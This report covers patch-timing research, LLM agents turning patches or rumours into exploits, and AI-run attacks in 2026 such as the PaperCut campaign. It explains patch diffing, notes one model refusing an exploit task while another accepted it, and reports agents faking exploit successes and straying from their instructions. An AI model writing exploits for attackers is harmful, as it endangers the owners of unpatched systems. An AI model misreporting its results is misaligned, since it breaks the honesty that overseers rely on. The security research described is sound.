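Installing a fix on one machine may take minutes, but finding the affected machines takes longer, as Log4j showed. Confusion about which products have the flaw adds to the work. In 2002 many suppliers told customers to reinstall every program that used OpenSSL, even those the flaw did not affect. Rescorla suspects that some owners did nothing because the job looked much bigger than it was.

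Defenders then test the patch, because a fix can break a program that depends on the old behaviour. Many systems must stop or restart to take the update, so a hospital or a factory waits for planned downtime. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) also notes that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration certify some medical systems in a fixed configuration, which makes any change slow.

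Some owners have no patch to install because the manufacturer has stopped supporting a device that will go on working for years. Others have to wait because the flaw is in software built into other software, and each supplier in turn must release an update, as with Log4j and the firewalls attacked through PHP2Shell.

People also tire of updates. The OpenSSL fix of July 2002 introduced a way to crash servers, and the developers released a better version ten days later. At day 27, fewer than 5% of the servers Rescorla studied ran the better version. He concluded that users have "a limited appetite for security fixes" and that developers should put everything into the first one.

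#### How much vulnerable Log4j is left

Nobody knows how many systems still run a version of Log4j with the Log4Shell flaw, but the security firm Tenable has partial figures. It found the flaw on 10% of the machines and other assets it tested in December 2021 and on 2.5% by October 2022, so the share halved about every five months. Yet 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable asset. Fixing the last copy takes longer than fixing a typical one, which also explains the gap between Qualys's 9 days and Verizon's 43. On 29% of the affected assets, the flaw had come back after a full fix, which can happen when someone installs an old copy of a program.

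In late 2023 the software-testing firm Veracode reported that 38% of the applications it had scanned used a vulnerable version of Log4j. Most of these ran Log4j 1, which is no longer supported but does not have the Log4Shell flaw. Only 2.8% of the scanned applications had that flaw.

Sonatype, which runs the Maven Central store of Java components, counted about 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025 and found that some 40 million, or 13%, were of versions with the Log4Shell vulnerability. These figures don't count running systems, and automated build tools may download the same file thousands of times. But safe versions had been available for more than three years, so projects that nobody had updated were still adding new vulnerable copies to the old ones that survived.

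### The case for waiting

Installing a patch at once has a cost if the patch is faulty. Beattie and colleagues weighed this against the risk of a break-in. Let *f*(*t*) be the chance that a patch still thought good *t* days after its release is in fact bad, *b*(*t*) the chance of a break-in by then on an unpatched system, and *C* the cost of a break-in divided by the cost of a bad patch. If installation itself is cheap, the owner should patch as soon as

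*f*(*t*) ≤ *C* × *b*(*t*)

The left side falls with time, as other people install the patch and report problems. The right side rises as attackers get to work.

To estimate how often patches are faulty, Beattie and colleagues looked up 112 patches from 1999 to 2001 and found that developers had later revised or withdrawn 20 of them, or 18%. Half of the problems were discovered within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. Discoveries slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days before patching.

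That advice rests on only half of the model, because they had no usable data for *b*. Under the full model, it is often best to patch quickly. If a break-in would cost ten times as much as a bad patch, an owner facing an 18% chance of a fault should patch immediately once the chance of a break-in exceeds 1.8%. The chance passed that threshold within hours for an internet-facing server with the Drupal flaw of 2014, but it might take months for a flaw that only a colleague at the next desk could exploit.

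The 18% also includes patches that were incomplete rather than harmful, which are no reason to delay patching. Log4j 2.15.0 would count as a bad patch because Apache had to follow it with three more, but anyone who waited for the last one was exposed to the original flaw for 17 extra days. Beattie and colleagues also admit in a footnote that waiting works less well if everyone does it, because then nobody finds the faults.

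The CrowdStrike outage is the strongest recent argument for caution in installing updates. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which makes software that detects intruders, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct loss to the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. That is comparable to the damage from the NotPetya malware, which spread partly because people had not patched their computers.

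Customers could not have delayed the update, and even those who had chosen to run an older version of the program received it. It did not fix a vulnerability, but a security patch could fail in the same way. The supplier could have prevented the outage with a staged release, updating a small group of machines first and continuing only if they kept working. The faulty update crashed machines almost as soon as it reached them, so an hour's trial would have been enough. A short trial gives little protection against faults that take longer to appear, such as slow damage to stored files. For most patches, though, a staged release offers a middle option between updating everything today and waiting 30 days.

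### US federal deadlines

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch, and its deadlines show how official expectations have changed. Its April 2019 directive, BOD 19-02, gave agencies 15 days from detection to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. The deadlines depended on a flaw's severity, regardless of whether anyone was attacking it.

BOD 22-01, which created CISA's catalog in November 2021, required federal agencies to patch flaws that were known to have been exploited. The default deadline was two weeks for flaws with CVE numbers from 2021 onward and six months for older ones, but CISA gave agencies 21 days for most entries. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

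The directive of 10 June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), replaced both. It sets the deadline by four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

Agencies have to answer the first of the four questions themselves, but CISA publishes the answers to the other three for every CVE number. The four answers can combine in 16 ways, which Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sorts into five tiers.

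| Deadline | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Flaws in the catalog that give total control |
| 3 days | Some others, such as a flaw outside the catalog that gives total control of an exposed system through an automated attack |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalog, and several high-risk ones outside it |
| 60 days | Lower risks, such as an automated attack that gives partial control of an internal system |
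| Next major upgrade | Flaws for which all four answers are reassuring |

At one large agency, CISA found that only 1% of vulnerable copies fell under the three-day deadlines and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, which leaves less than 39% for the 14-day and 60-day tiers. The directive therefore requires much faster patching of a few flaws and allows slower patching of most, so it is less drastic than the three-day deadlines suggest.

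Organisations still patch far too slowly to meet a three-day deadline. To fix 95% of copies in that time, an agency would have to fix half of the remaining copies about every 17 hours. By Verizon's figures, organisations at their best fix 30% to 40% of copies of the flaws in the catalog within a week. The comparison is a little unfair, since Verizon's figure covers every flaw in the catalog and the deadline covers only the worst. But Tenable still expects a heavy burden, because agencies must track the four answers for every flaw on every system and update the deadline whenever an answer changes.

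The check for intruders adds to the work. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA's guidance gives agencies two hours from a flaw's listing to decide whether the check applies. They should then save the contents of a machine's memory before patching, since a restart would erase them, and finish a report within 72 hours. A small agency with no weekend staff will struggle to meet these deadlines.

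Agencies have 180 days, until about 7 December 2026, to meet the full deadlines. In October, CISA gave agencies three days to patch PHP2Shell, counted from its listing in the catalog. That deadline fell eight days after PHP released a fix and twelve days after the first known attempt to exploit the flaw. Agencies that met it could still have been attacked before they patched, which is a good reason to check for intruders as well.

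### When there is no patch to install

When a flaw is a zero-day, or a product's maker has not yet released a fix, the surest protection is to disconnect the system from the internet, as Japanese banks did during PHP2Shell. This stops any attack that has to come from outside, whatever the flaw, but it also stops the service. Many systems, though, do not need to be reachable from the internet. The firewall management pages attacked through PHP2Shell were open to the whole internet, although only the owners' staff needed them.

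Under BOD 26-04, taking a system off the public internet can lengthen the deadline for patching it, but not for every flaw. According to Tenable, a catalogued flaw that gives an attacker total control must be fixed within three days even on an internal system. Log4Shell is an argument for that rule, because attackers could use it to reach machines deep inside a network.

Filtering blocks requests that look like attacks while keeping the service running. A company such as Cloudflare can add a rule for all its customers within hours of a disclosure, long before most of them patch. But filters match known forms of an attack, and during Log4Shell attackers soon found ways to disguise the text in their requests. Blocking a server's outgoing connections was more reliable because it stopped the usual attack however that text was written.

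Changing a setting can also remove the danger. In 2002, administrators could have closed the OpenSSL hole with one line in a configuration file, which would have switched off an outdated protocol that almost nobody needed. At most 10 of Rescorla's 891 servers had this change made. More than 90% of suppliers' advisories left out the fact that only systems with the old protocol were vulnerable, so most administrators probably never learned they had the option.

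Automatic updates can't help until a fix exists, but then they are the only method likely to reach ordinary owners within hours. Drupal's users had seven hours to patch in 2014, much of it at night in Europe, and had to install the fix themselves. WordPress has installed its minor security releases automatically by default since 2013. A supplier that installs updates automatically takes over the risk of a bad patch from its users, and needs to release updates in stages, which CrowdStrike did not do. The stages have to be short, because users in the last group remain vulnerable until the update reaches them.

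## Experiments in turning a patch into an exploit

Another drawback of releasing an update in stages is that the first people to receive the patch can study it while everyone else waits. They can see what the developers changed, and from that they can usually work out what was wrong. By 2008 skilled people could often turn a major patch into a working exploit within a day. By early 2026 an AI agent given only the fix could trigger more than half of a set of Linux flaws, in about 20 minutes and for about $4 each. Taking control of a well-defended program is much harder, but in May 2026 the strongest model in one test did so for 18 of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code.

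### What a fix gives away

Many flaws exist because a program accepts input it should reject, and the fix adds the missing check. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example. A program takes a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. It stores numbers in 32 bits, so a sum of 2³² or more wraps round to almost zero, and the program reserves far too little memory. The fixed version stops unless the sum is larger than the original number.

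Only three of the 4.3 billion possible inputs fail the new check. Someone trying inputs at random would need about 1.4 billion attempts on average to find one, but anyone who reads the check can work out all three.

Real programs are harder, and getting from a patch to an exploit takes four steps:

1. Locate the change. In open source software anyone can read it. For a product like Windows, a tool has to compare the old and new programs, and many of the differences it finds mean nothing.
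2. Infer the flaw, by working out which inputs the old version handled wrongly.
3. Reach the faulty code, by building a file or a network message that gets that far through the program.
4. Make the exploit reliable, so that it does something useful to an attacker, gets past the system's defences and works on more than one version.

Errata Security, a security firm that did this work a couple of times a month, wrote in a 2008 blog post, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation*, that the third step was usually the hardest. The fourth was easy about half the time and could otherwise take several days. The firm still thought that somebody probably had a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch for any major flaw.

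Defenders also used patch diffing. The people who found the flaw that the 2003 Blaster worm exploited refused to publish details, so the post's author, who then worked on intrusion detection at ISS, recovered them from Microsoft's patch in order to write a filter.

### Five Microsoft patches in 2008

Brumley and colleagues automated part of this process. Their system compared the unpatched and patched versions of a program, identified the checks the patch had added, and generated a formula for the conditions an input must meet to reach a check and fail it. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a formula, then produced an input, which the researchers ran on the unpatched version to confirm that it caused harm.

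They tried five Microsoft patches and got an exploit from each. The times include comparing the two versions.

| Patched software | Time | What the exploit did |
|---|---|---|
| Web server filter | 28 seconds | Read protected files |
| Windows graphics | 2 minutes | Crashed a program, or took control after repeated attempts |
| PNG image display | 2 minutes | Crashed a program, or took control after repeated attempts |
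| Windows networking | 3 minutes | Froze the computer |
| Component used by Internet Explorer | 6 minutes | Crashed the browser, or took control after repeated attempts |

For three of the five, the researchers knew of no public exploit. But they counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, even one that only crashed the program. Errata Security objected that such inputs were not working exploits, and that the system had automated only a step that usually takes a person a few minutes. The objection is fair for the three memory flaws, where an attacker had to keep relaunching the attack until the program's memory happened to have the layout the exploit required. It is weaker for the web server filter, because an input that reads protected files needs no further work. Flaws of that kind also led to the fastest mass attacks after 2014.

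The experiment used only five chosen patches, so it cannot be used to estimate a success rate, and the method worked only on fixes that add a check. Brumley and colleagues argued that defenders should still plan for the worst case. Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80% of the computers that checked for a patch, so the first recipients could have attacked other computers before those had a chance to download it.

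One of their remedies was to send everyone an encrypted patch and publish the short key later, so that all users could install the patch at the same moment. That would delay the fix for everybody and miss computers that were switched off. It would also remove the protection a staged release offers against a faulty patch, and the CrowdStrike outage showed that this protection can matter just as much.

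### Spotting security fixes in Firefox's public code

An attacker who watches an open source project may not have to wait for a patch to be released. Firefox's developers added each fix to their public code before shipping it to users, trusting that nobody would notice it among dozens of ordinary changes a day. Barth, Li and colleagues (2011) tested that assumption on Firefox 3 in *How Open Should Open Source Be?* In about a year of development, only 125 of some 14,500 changes fixed vulnerabilities.

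At first, finding security fixes took almost no skill. The description of a change often gave the number of a bug report, and if the public could not open that report, the bug was probably a security flaw. An attacker could have identified a security fix this way on 260 of 300 days.

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, began to disguise the descriptions of its code changes after outsiders exploited them. Barth and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning program on the remaining information, such as each change's author, its size and the part of the code it touched. An attacker who read the two most suspicious changes each day would have known of an unreleased fix for an extra 148 days out of 229. That is 6.4 times the exposure caused by users' delay in installing updates. Even reading two changes a day at random would have added more than two months.

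These figures assume that the attacker could exploit a flaw as soon as they spotted its fix. The researchers built no exploits, so 148 days is an upper limit on how long an attacker could have used this method. They advised Mozilla to keep fixes in a private copy of the code, open only to trusted testers, until the release.

### Language models, from 15 flaws to hundreds

In 2024 Fang and colleagues gave 15 known flaws to an agent, a language model that can run tools and act on the results. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, exploited 87% of the flaws when it had their CVE descriptions. Without the descriptions it exploited 7% (Madhavapeddy, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, 2026). GPT-3.5, open models and commercial scanners exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

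The well-known 87% figure represents 13 of 15 flaws. The sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and another choice of flaws could give a very different result. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested agents on web applications, and the best agents exploited 25% of the flaws when given a description and 13% without one. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three leading agents on 80 CVEs. They did well on flaws in simple libraries but consistently failed when the target had several components or required a login.

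An agent with web access can also use a CVE number to look up a finished exploit, so it may succeed without writing one. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *Patch-to-PoC* by cutting their agent off from the internet. For each of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they gave the agent only the fix and a copy of the kernel from just before the fix. The agent succeeded if it used the flaw to crash that copy.

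The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, succeeded with 56 of the 100 flaws on its first attempt, and repeated attempts raised the total to 64. The average run took 19 minutes and cost $4, while successful runs averaged 12 minutes and $2.50. The success rate stayed above 50% for flaws reported after the model's training data ended, so memorised exploits do not explain its success. But all 100 flaws came from a Google programme that pays researchers for working exploits, so they were more exploitable than typical kernel bugs.

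These prices weaken the hope that attackers will miss a security fix among many other changes. Firefox 3 received about 39 changes a day, and in 2011 an attacker had to choose which two to read. Failed runs in *Patch-to-PoC* cost about $6, so an attacker could run an agent on all 39 for about $230 a day. The cost per change might be several times higher for Firefox than for the Linux kernel, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency could still afford it.

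*FORGE* (2026) describes a larger trial, covering 603 CVEs at an average cost of $1.50 each. The system built a small application containing each flaw and then attacked it. It triggered 409 of the flaws (68%) but fully compromised only 33 of the applications (5%). Most of the other triggered flaws had some harmful effect short of full control. If the average cost covers all 603 attempts, each full compromise cost about $27. When the system failed to trigger a flaw, it was nearly always because it could not build or start the test application. An application written to contain a flaw is probably easier to attack than a commercial product that has the same flaw among years' worth of other code.

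Agents also sometimes claim success when they haven't exploited the vulnerability. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) lists fake exploits and attacks on mock-ups as recurring failures. When the researchers asked other models to judge the results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted nearly everything and OpenAI's o3 rejected correct exploits. Pu and colleagues inspected the main model's successful runs by hand and counted any that cheated as failures. A success rate is unreliable if the check behind it is unreliable, which is one reason to trust a test that a machine can score without judgement.

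### From a crash to control

David Brumley returned to the subject 18 years after the Microsoft experiment. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. Each agent received the patch, a short description and a working copy of the vulnerable engine with all its usual defences on.

ExploitBench scores 16 abilities in five tiers. An agent first has to reach the changed code, then trigger the flaw, then read or alter memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain such flaws. It then has to reach memory outside the sandbox, and finally take control and run its own code. The scoring program checks most of the abilities with random values that change at every attempt, so an agent can't pass by printing the expected answer.

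The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but almost always stopped at the sandbox. Only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, for a single flaw and with OpenAI's own software around the model. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, did so for 18 of the 41 flaws without such help. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's own researchers, reports a total of 21 when counting runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or to finish.

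In one case, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the approach the model used, but dismissed it as too complex. This is good evidence that the model did more than repeat published work.

Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws, which gives some idea of how much skill writing one normally takes. Even a fully successful exploit gives an attacker control of only something like one browser tab, and taking over the computer usually requires further flaws.

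#### Why the scores differ

Government evaluators and AI companies now report ExploitBench scores as the percentage of its goals that a model reached. The first column comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenAI, quoted in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. The second column gives averages out of 16, converted to percentages, from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. The third comes from a later comparison by OpenAI, quoted in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*.

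| Model | CAISI and OpenAI | Public leaderboard, no prompting | OpenAI's later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 60% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 27% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 73.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | – | 78% |

Mythos Preview's score ranges from 57% to 74%. Different budgets or different software around the model could explain the gap, so only figures within the same column can be safely compared. Models also earn points for reaching and crashing the faulty code, so Opus 4.8's score of 38.1% does not mean that it took control of 38% of its targets.

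Even so, the third column shows that GPT-5.6 Sol, which is broadly available, came within a point of a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Chinese developers may not be far behind. Willison (2026) quotes an evaluation in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 took control in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. The evaluation used only 100 tasks, so the two models could be equally good at them or some way apart.

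Older tests had hidden such differences because several models were already close to the maximum score, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. A second hard test, *ExploitGym*, has 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them, GPT-5.5 for 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 for 15.

ExploitGym is easier than ExploitBench in two ways. The agent starts with an input that already triggers the flaw, and the main runs switched off defences such as the V8 sandbox. But agents had only two hours per task, and the models still had some success with common defences on. Cheng and colleagues add that Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets, counting those where it used a different flaw from the one assigned. Such substitutions are a nuisance for a benchmark, but the other flaw would be just as useful to an attacker.

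### When a rumour is enough

All these agents received a patch, a description or a triggering input. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that a vaguer hint could be enough. Someone using Anthropic's Claude Fable had found that cohttp, an OCaml component for web servers, let visitors read files they should not see. Before studying the proposed fix, Madhavapeddy pointed an agent at the affected code and told it only the general kind of problem to look for.

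Claude Fable refused the task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, accepted it and found several related problems. The agent then built an exploit against a test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy concluded that anyone who had heard roughly what the flaw was could have exploited it before the patch was public.

The hint was a fairly good rumour because it included both the affected code and the type of flaw, which together cover most of the first two steps from a patch to an exploit. The flaw was also an old, simple kind in a small component. A rumour that "there is something wrong in Windows" would help an agent much less. Still, the result fits the gap that Fang and colleagues found between success rates of 87% with a description and 7% without, because much of an attacker's work is finding the flaw.

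CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the report of the flaw to 11 August, the public pull request with the fix to 14 August and the corrected release to 20 August. About ten minutes after the pull request was opened, Madhavapeddy's own website began to receive requests that fitted the flaw. Madhavapeddy, who had opened the pull request, took this as a sign that automated systems were watching public code. If so, the exploit window was about minus six days, because the attacks began before the corrected release. But scanners try this old type of attack on web servers all the time, so some or all of the requests could have been a coincidence.

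#### Projects that fix flaws in public

The six days between the public fix and the release are a problem regardless of who sent those requests. Log4j's users had faced a similar gap of about four days. Pu and colleagues cite findings that Linux kernel fixes often take dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to get from the main code to the versions people run. If an agent can trigger a flaw in 20 minutes, an attacker has almost all of that time left to build and use an exploit.

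People can exploit the gap without AI. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a security developer posted a link to a public Linux fix without comment. A researcher who knew what such links usually meant worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and published it five days before the agreed secrecy period was due to end. AI mainly lets someone search for these cases in bulk. According to Bressers (2026) in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, searching for fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from its released versions used to be very hard and is now very easy.

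The 2011 advice to Mozilla, to keep fixes private until the release, looks better now than it did then, but fewer people can check a private fix. Madhavapeddy made the cohttp fix public so that more people would check it, and Log4j's series of corrections shows what can happen when a fix gets too little checking. Working in private does not stop rumours either, and a question on a mailing list may be enough to start a search for the flaw. According to a reader's summary under *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), Madhavapeddy also proposed releasing updates continuously and having large web carriers filter attacks in the meantime.

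Releasing faster is hard for volunteers. In a comment that Willison quotes, the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, said the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something worth looking at. The wait for a CVE number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks, so the project was releasing fixes before it had numbers for them. As with Log4j, the maintainers of a component like cohttp also can't install the fix for its users.

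### How far the tests resemble attacks

The tests are easier than real attacks in some ways. Most of the flaws they use come from collections of exploitable flaws, whereas many real patches fix bugs that nobody could exploit. The agents also receive a working copy of the vulnerable software, but an attacker may have to obtain a particular firewall or reconstruct a company's set-up. *FORGE* could design its own targets, yet it failed to produce a running one for 30% of its CVEs.

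In other ways the tests understate what an attacker could do. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) points out that models often refuse to write exploits, which lowers their measured success. An attacker can switch to a model that does not refuse, as Madhavapeddy did, or keep trying beyond the test's budget.

A working exploit must then succeed against computers that are in use and may be monitored, and many of the published PHP2Shell exploits did not. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that, in a UK AI Security Institute test that went beyond the exploit itself, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a company whose staff respond to alarms.

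The tests are most informative about cost and skill. In 2008, 24 hours was already enough to turn the patch for a famous flaw into an exploit, and cutting that to 20 minutes makes little difference to an organisation that patches in two weeks. But skilled people could do this for only a few patches at a time, and RAND's exploit developers took a median of 22 days to make an exploit reliable. At $4 per flaw, running an agent on all 10,740 flaws disclosed in August 2026 would cost an attacker about $43,000. Most attempts would produce nothing or only a crash, and many of the rest would affect products that few people use. The attacker could then assign the few skilled people available to the results that looked promising.

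## Attacks and disclosures in 2026, with AI on both sides

On 31 August 2026 an attacker set AI agents to work on a new patch for PaperCut, a program that manages shared printers. The agents broke into the first real victim in under four hours and had compromised at least 440 systems by 2 September. Yet the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure was about the same in early 2026 as in the two previous years. Companies with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, with no sign that attackers exploited more of them. So far, AI's clearest effect on attacks has been to increase the number of systems one attacker can work through, which counts of exploited flaws do not measure.

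### PaperCut was under attack before the advisory

On 27 August PaperCut's developers announced that they were investigating attacks on two versions of the program that customers run on their own servers. According to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026), a university's security team gave the company the information it needed to reproduce the problem, which was two flaws that, used together, let a stranger run commands on the server. Attackers were therefore exploiting the flaws before the advisory, so the exploit window was already negative before the AI-run campaign began.

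The company released its first emergency patches at about 16:10 UTC that day, skipping its normal release process. Attackers could get around the first version, and the second was also incomplete, so owners who installed only the early patches were not fully protected. A third version was out by 1 September.

### Four days of waiting and four hours of work

The second wave came from an attacker whom GreyNoise describes as probably Russian-speaking. The firm had been tracking one of the attacker's addresses since early July because of attacks on other companies' firewalls and network devices. Against PaperCut, the attacker used Codex, OpenAI's tool that lets a model write and run code, but connected it to a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The main events in GreyNoise's log are listed below, with the first patch added for comparison.

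| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut releases its first emergency patches |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker opens a workspace and downloads the advisory and the software from before and after the fix |
| 31 August, 15:54 | The agents compare the two versions and develop exploits |
| 31 August, 16:09 | A scanning tool finds 462 possible targets |
| 31 August, 16:35 | The agents build a small test network |
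| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign begins and breaks into 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 systems compromised |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, for a total of at least 440 systems |

The first break-in came 3 hours and 55 minutes after the attacker started and just over four days after the first patch. Most of those four days passed before the agents did anything. Errata Security's estimate for a major patch in 2008 was 24 hours. If skilled people had needed that long for the same work, the first break-in would have come about 20 hours later, on 1 September. The delay would have helped some owners, but the first patch came out on Thursday 27 August, so many had little more than the Friday and the Monday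 to install it in either case.

The attacker may also have had help from other people's work. The agents began by searching for public exploits, and by 31 August a public testing tool included a module for the PaperCut flaws. Attackers were also exploiting flaws of this kind quickly long before AI could help, as they did with Drupal in 2014.

CISA listed both flaws on 31 August. The shortest deadline in its June directive, three days from listing, would have fallen on 3 September, a day after the last recorded break-in.

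### What the agents did after breaking in

Worms have spread faster than eleven organisations in 26 seconds. Slammer infected most of its victims within ten minutes in 2003, but it did the same thing to every machine. An intruder who wants to take over an organisation has to explore each network and adapt to what is there, which has usually taken a person's time.

The PaperCut attacker gave this work to hundreds of agents, which collected passwords or other login data from 280 of the 440 systems. The 440 systems belonged to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could name, in 48 countries. Almost half of the systems were in education. At one American high school, the agents went from first entry to full control of the network in seven minutes.

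The agents gained full control at only 12 organisations. (The true number may be 13, since GreyNoise's breakdown by country leaves out the Australian network in its own log.) Good defences explain part of this, and Cloudflare's filter blocked at least one attack. But the attacker also left many victims alone after the first break-in. Where the agents took full control, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes, so the low total may partly reflect what the attacker chose to pursue. The total also understates the damage, because someone can use or sell stolen passwords later.

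A second account comes from the attacker's own files, which a careless setting had left open to anyone on the internet. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes in which an AI assistant recorded what it had finished, what had gone wrong and what to try next, so that a later session could carry on. On 1 September one run had 517 targets. A summary from the same day sorted 291 failures by cause:

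- In 161 cases the attack ran but returned no result.
- In 60 cases it could run commands but could not create the account it wanted.
- In 56 cases the server rejected a change to its settings.
- The other 14 were mostly timeouts.

Each group needed a different remedy, and the assistant used such lists to plan the next attempt. The software could retry unfinished targets up to 100 times. A person could do all of this, but sorting hundreds of failed break-ins is tedious, and criminals have usually been able to move on to an easier victim. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI greatly reduced the human effort but contributed no new technique.

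A person was still in charge. The notes mention requests from "the user", who interrupted one long scan, and GreyNoise's log includes the software's prompts for permission to continue. The agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but at least 20 of the compromised systems were in countries on it. GreyNoise treats this as agents departing from their instructions. Blackpoint Cyber found that the list changed during the campaign, and that a later note repeated the instruction to exclude Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, where 16 of the 20 systems were. The attacker may have relaxed the rule for a time, or noticed the mistake and tried to correct it.

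### Google's reports of May and November

PaperCut's flaws were already public when the agents started, but AI can also help attackers find unreported flaws. On 11 May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed a criminal had developed with AI. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular free tool for managing servers, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Several criminal groups planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google found it first and worked with the tool's developers on a fix, which may have prevented the attacks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own errors had probably hampered the exploit too.

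Google's evidence for AI is the script's textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. This is strong evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a criminal could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google has high confidence that AI helped with both, noting that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of error that language models are good at spotting and conventional testing tools often miss.

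State-backed groups also used AI on known flaws. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send AI thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVEs and check proofs of concept, which would give it more working exploits than it could manage by hand. A group with suspected links to China used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company.

The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a move from simple requests of this kind to multi-agent systems that work without supervision. Its main example is a tool that Google calls "exploit_agent". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the tool continuously compares the code of widely used programs before and after each patch, infers what the flaw was, drafts an exploit and launches it. Files on the attackers' server suggested that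 the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google attributes the operation to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but names no group or government.

This tool could matter more for the exploit window than the PaperCut campaign did. The PaperCut attacker took four days to start on the patch but only four hours to use it, and a tool that watches for patches around the clock removes most of the initial delay. How much time it saves in practice is unclear, because Otto's account gives neither the time from a patch to an attack nor the number of successful break-ins. Automatically drafted exploits also may not work. In the days after PHP's October fixes, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

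Other attackers have similar tools. Otto reports that Google saw attackers use freely available attack systems against an American aerospace organisation and several targets in Asia. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that both state-backed groups and criminals are adopting such systems. The systems make attacks faster but less stealthy, since the agents leave plenty of traces for investigators.

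### Project Glasswing and the rise in disclosures

For much of 2026, defenders had a better model than the PaperCut attacker did. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open source software. The 12 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Anthropic, and some had already been using the model for several weeks. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed on 2 June. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not take part because Anthropic's terms exclude them from all its models.

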